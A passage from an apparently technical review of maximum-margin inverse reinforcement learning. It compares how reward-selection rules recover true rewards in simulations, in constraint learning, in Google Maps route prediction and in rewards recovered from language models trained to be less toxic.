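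### The case for staying away from the edges

Weights in the interior of the consistent set are still preferable, because weights on an edge produce a tie. Breaking the tie the wrong way lowers the driver's reward by 0.2 at the first junction but by 2.4 at the second. A learner who doesn't know w* can't tell which tie is harmless, but the margin criterion avoids both.

Central weights also do well on average if nothing is known about where w* lies. If every direction in the driver's original 45-degree wedge is equally likely to be the intended one, the average distance from w* is as follows:

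- 11.3 degrees for the incenter
- 11.6 degrees for the raw margin's choice
- 15 degrees for a consistent direction picked at random
- 22.5 degrees for a direction on an edge

Demonstrators differ widely, which the averages don't show. This driver's w* lies close to an edge, and a random consistent direction would be 18.5 degrees from it on average. The incenter is barely closer, at 18.1 degrees, and the raw-margin direction is farther, at 22.2 degrees. The advantage of a central choice therefore depends on how common such near-ties are among the people whose rewards the method must recover.

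### Simulations with known costs

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested whether the choice among consistent weights matters. In each problem, a simulated expert made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy each of six products, to minimize total cost under four constraints. The researchers drew ten true cost vectors at random, with each cost between 0 and 1. For each vector, they generated 100 training problems and 100 test problems with new constraints.

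They then compared seven ways of picking a cost vector from the consistent set. Every vector in that set makes the training decisions optimal, so any difference in the results came from the selection rule. They measured the distance between the learned and true cost vectors after scaling both to the same length. On new problems, they measured how much the learned decisions differed from the expert's and how much more the learned decisions cost under the true vector.

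The incenter clearly outperformed the plain circumcenter on all three measures. It also outperformed an arbitrary consistent vector and two earlier methods from inverse optimization. Two variants that replace the circular cones of the incenter and circumcenter with ellipsoidal ones did about as well as the incenter but took much longer to compute:

| Selection rule | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|
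| Any consistent vector | 69 |
| Incenter | 98 |
| Ellipsoidal incenter | 915 |
| Circumcenter | 1,323 |
| Ellipsoidal circumcenter | 1,345 |

The researchers suggest that the three best rules do well because they keep the weights in the interior of the consistent set, whereas the circumcenter can lie on the set's edge. The circumcenter is also designed for the worst case, but the experiment measured averages over random cost vectors.

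This is the best evidence here that a normalized margin can help recover a reward, but the conditions favored the method. The true costs were random, so a central choice should be good on average. Every feature was a yes-or-no decision, so the features had the same scale. The new problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, which makes this a mild test of transfer. The seven rules didn't include the average of the consistent vectors, a natural alternative when costs are random. As the number of training examples grew, the learned costs generally came closer to the true ones, while the margin could not grow.

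The second argument for a margin is that it tolerates noisy data. In the noisy experiment described earlier, the Augmented Suboptimality Loss beat both the plain suboptimality loss and the predictability loss, which directly measures how far the learner's decision is from the expert's. The true costs lay between −1 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the test decisions had no noise. Fitting the noisy decisions as closely as possible gave worse decisions on new problems than requiring a margin, and took 6,192 seconds instead of 241.

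### New tasks under shared limits

A harder test of transfer gives the learner a new goal. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider demonstrators who have different goals but respect the same limits, such as drivers with different destinations who all keep a safe distance. The learner has to infer these limits from the demonstrations and then pursue a new reward within them.

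The researchers adapted IRL to this problem in three ways. They inferred a reward for each demonstrator and averaged the results, learned one shared penalty together with the individual rewards, or learned the shared penalty when the individual rewards were already known. In each case, they added the learned average or penalty to the new reward and planned with the sum.

Lindner and colleagues ran the maximum-margin versions on three-by-three grids with two goal cells and two limits on how often the agent could visit three of the cells. Over 100 random seeds, these versions broke the limits and sometimes collected little reward. They earned slightly more reward than versions based on maximum entropy IRL but were less safe. Lindner and colleagues' own method, which treats any mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe and plans only within that set, stayed within the limits.

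The larger experiments used only maximum entropy IRL, so they don't measure what a margin contributes. In a driving simulator, the learner saw cars turn left and right at an intersection and then had to go straight. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with the new reward, such as the speed limit. They broke the limits substantially more often on the new task than on the original ones.

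Lindner and colleagues think this happened because the learned penalty no longer had the right size relative to the new reward. Margin methods have the same problem, since they set the size of the weights by convention. For the driver, a required gap of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and a required gap of 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.4). Both vectors lead to the same roads, so the demonstration can't show which is right. But if a new job adds a reward of 1 for a two-minute detour to deliver a parcel, the choice of vector changes what the car does. The penalty for the detour is 1.2 under the first vector, so the car skips it, and 0.6 under the second, so the car takes it.

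No choice of weights would fix every case. Lindner and colleagues prove that under some limits on behavior, any reward IRL could return has optimal policies that break those limits. For example, if a driver may use a certain road on at most one trip in three, the best allowed behavior may be to use it exactly that often. As with the coin-tossing driver, no reward makes that the only optimal policy. The failure on the small grids therefore comes partly from relying on a reward at all, not specifically from the margin.

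### Reproducing routes

Many of the older comparisons test how well a method reproduces demonstrated behavior. Ziebart and colleagues compared methods by how well they predicted taxi drivers' routes, and Neu and Szepesvári compared parsers' output with hand-parsed sentences. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a much larger test of the same kind. It splits two weeks of recorded trips by date into training and evaluation sets, and compares methods on 360,000 evaluation trips in nine metropolitan areas. A predicted route counts as correct only if it matches the traveler's route exactly, and the average drive in the full dataset covers about 100 road segments.

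The percentages of car routes matched were:

| Form of the reward | Maximum margin planning | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| Separate weight for each road segment | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Neural network plus segment weights | 46.8 | 50.1 |

Always choosing the fastest route matched 40.3 percent, and a hand-designed formula matched 42.7 percent. With so many trips, chance can't explain a difference of two or three points between methods. The authors say maximum margin planning did poorly because it isn't robust to real-world noise, which maximum entropy IRL allows for.

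Results for partial matches were similar. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.653 for maximum margin planning with linear rewards, 0.657 for the fastest route and 0.682 for the hand-designed formula. For mopeds and scooters, the method matched 46.9 percent of routes exactly, compared with 44.8 percent for the hand-designed formula and 49.1 percent for maximum entropy IRL.

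The form of the reward mattered more than the training method. Giving each road segment its own weight improved maximum margin planning by 6.1 points and reduced its disadvantage from 2.8 points to 0.7.

Weights that reproduced the demonstrations better were not necessarily closer to what travelers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model with segment weights learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which canceled the error and improved the predicted routes. That reward presumably doesn't reflect a preference for driving through gates, and it would be useless in another city because it applies to one piece of road.

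The authors also tested models trained in one region on trips in another, and accuracy dropped. They interpret this as a sign that travelers' preferences differ between regions. They don't compare the margin with other methods in this test.

Margin methods have worked well on new maps when the features and the loss suited the task, as in the satellite-image and off-road experiments described earlier. New terrain of a similar kind probably repeats many of the trade-offs in the training paths, so the demonstrations determine most of the new choices. The experiments didn't test how close the learned reward was to the intended one.

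### Rewards recovered from language models

Language models offer an unusual chance to test how close a recovered reward is to the intended one outside a toy problem, because researchers can choose the reward used in training. Joselowitz and colleagues had already used IRL to reconstruct language models' training rewards. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of IRL that concentrates on the comparisons that are hardest for the learner.

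The experiments began with small language models of 135 to 410 million parameters, trained to produce less toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so its scores stand in for the intended reward. The classifier only approximates what people consider toxic, so a recovered reward that matched it perfectly would reproduce its mistakes.

For each model, the researchers collected 20,000 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from before the training and one from after. The learner treats the later response as preferred and looks for a reward R that scores it higher. The maximum-margin version minimizes the average of

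max(0, 0.8 − [R(later response) − R(earlier response)])

This is a hinge objective that requires the same gap, 0.8, for every pair. The failure-aware version requires a larger gap for failures. One variant counts a pair as a failure if the current reward gives it the wrong order or nearly equal scores. In the other, the learner also uses true toxicity labels to find responses it has misjudged.

To measure reproduction, Patel and colleagues checked how well the reward separated preferred responses from the others. They report the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and higher is better. For closeness, they shifted and scaled the recovered scores and the classifier's scores to a common form and added up the differences. This distance, called STARC, is 0 for a perfect match and 2 at most. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart. For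 the 410-million-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | F1 (reproduction) | STARC distance (closeness) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin, failures found by the learner | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
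| Maximum entropy, failures found by the learner | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Requiring a larger margin on the failures the learner found itself improved reproduction but moved the reward further from the classifier's. The same happened with maximum entropy. The paper's text says the self-supervised version is closest to the classifier, but its reported numbers show the reverse. Only the variants that used true labels moved closer, and those labels give the learner extra information about the answer.

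The two-junction example may show why this can happen. The driver's choice is closest at the first junction. Tripling the required gap there, like tripling road A's loss, moves the value of a comfort point from 1.33 to 2 minutes, further from the driver's 0.6. Some comparisons are close because the demonstrator was nearly indifferent, and requiring a clear preference there misrepresents the demonstrator's preferences.

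Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, and they conclude that the method reduces ambiguity. For the linear rewards in their theorem, it does so less than this suggests, because any weights that satisfy w·d > 0 for every pair can be scaled up to satisfy any required gap. The stricter constraints therefore remove short weight vectors but no directions, except those that produce ties, and only the direction affects which response scores higher. A penalty on the size of the weights would make the learner avoid directions that produce near-ties, but the right direction may be one of them.

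The researchers also used the recovered rewards to retrain a 360-million-parameter model from its original state, then measured its toxicity on prompts held out from training. This comes closer to testing performance in a new setting, although the task was the same. About 9 percent of responses were toxic after training with a standard IRL reward, 6 percent with a failure-aware reward and 4 percent with the original classifier. So a recovered reward can be useful for training even if its scores differ considerably from the original ones.

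The choice of pairs also had a large effect. The recovered rewards came closer to the classifier's as the researchers increased the share of pairs in which a toxic response had become non-toxic. With few such pairs, all the methods did poorly, and the failure-aware version was sometimes worse than the standard ones.
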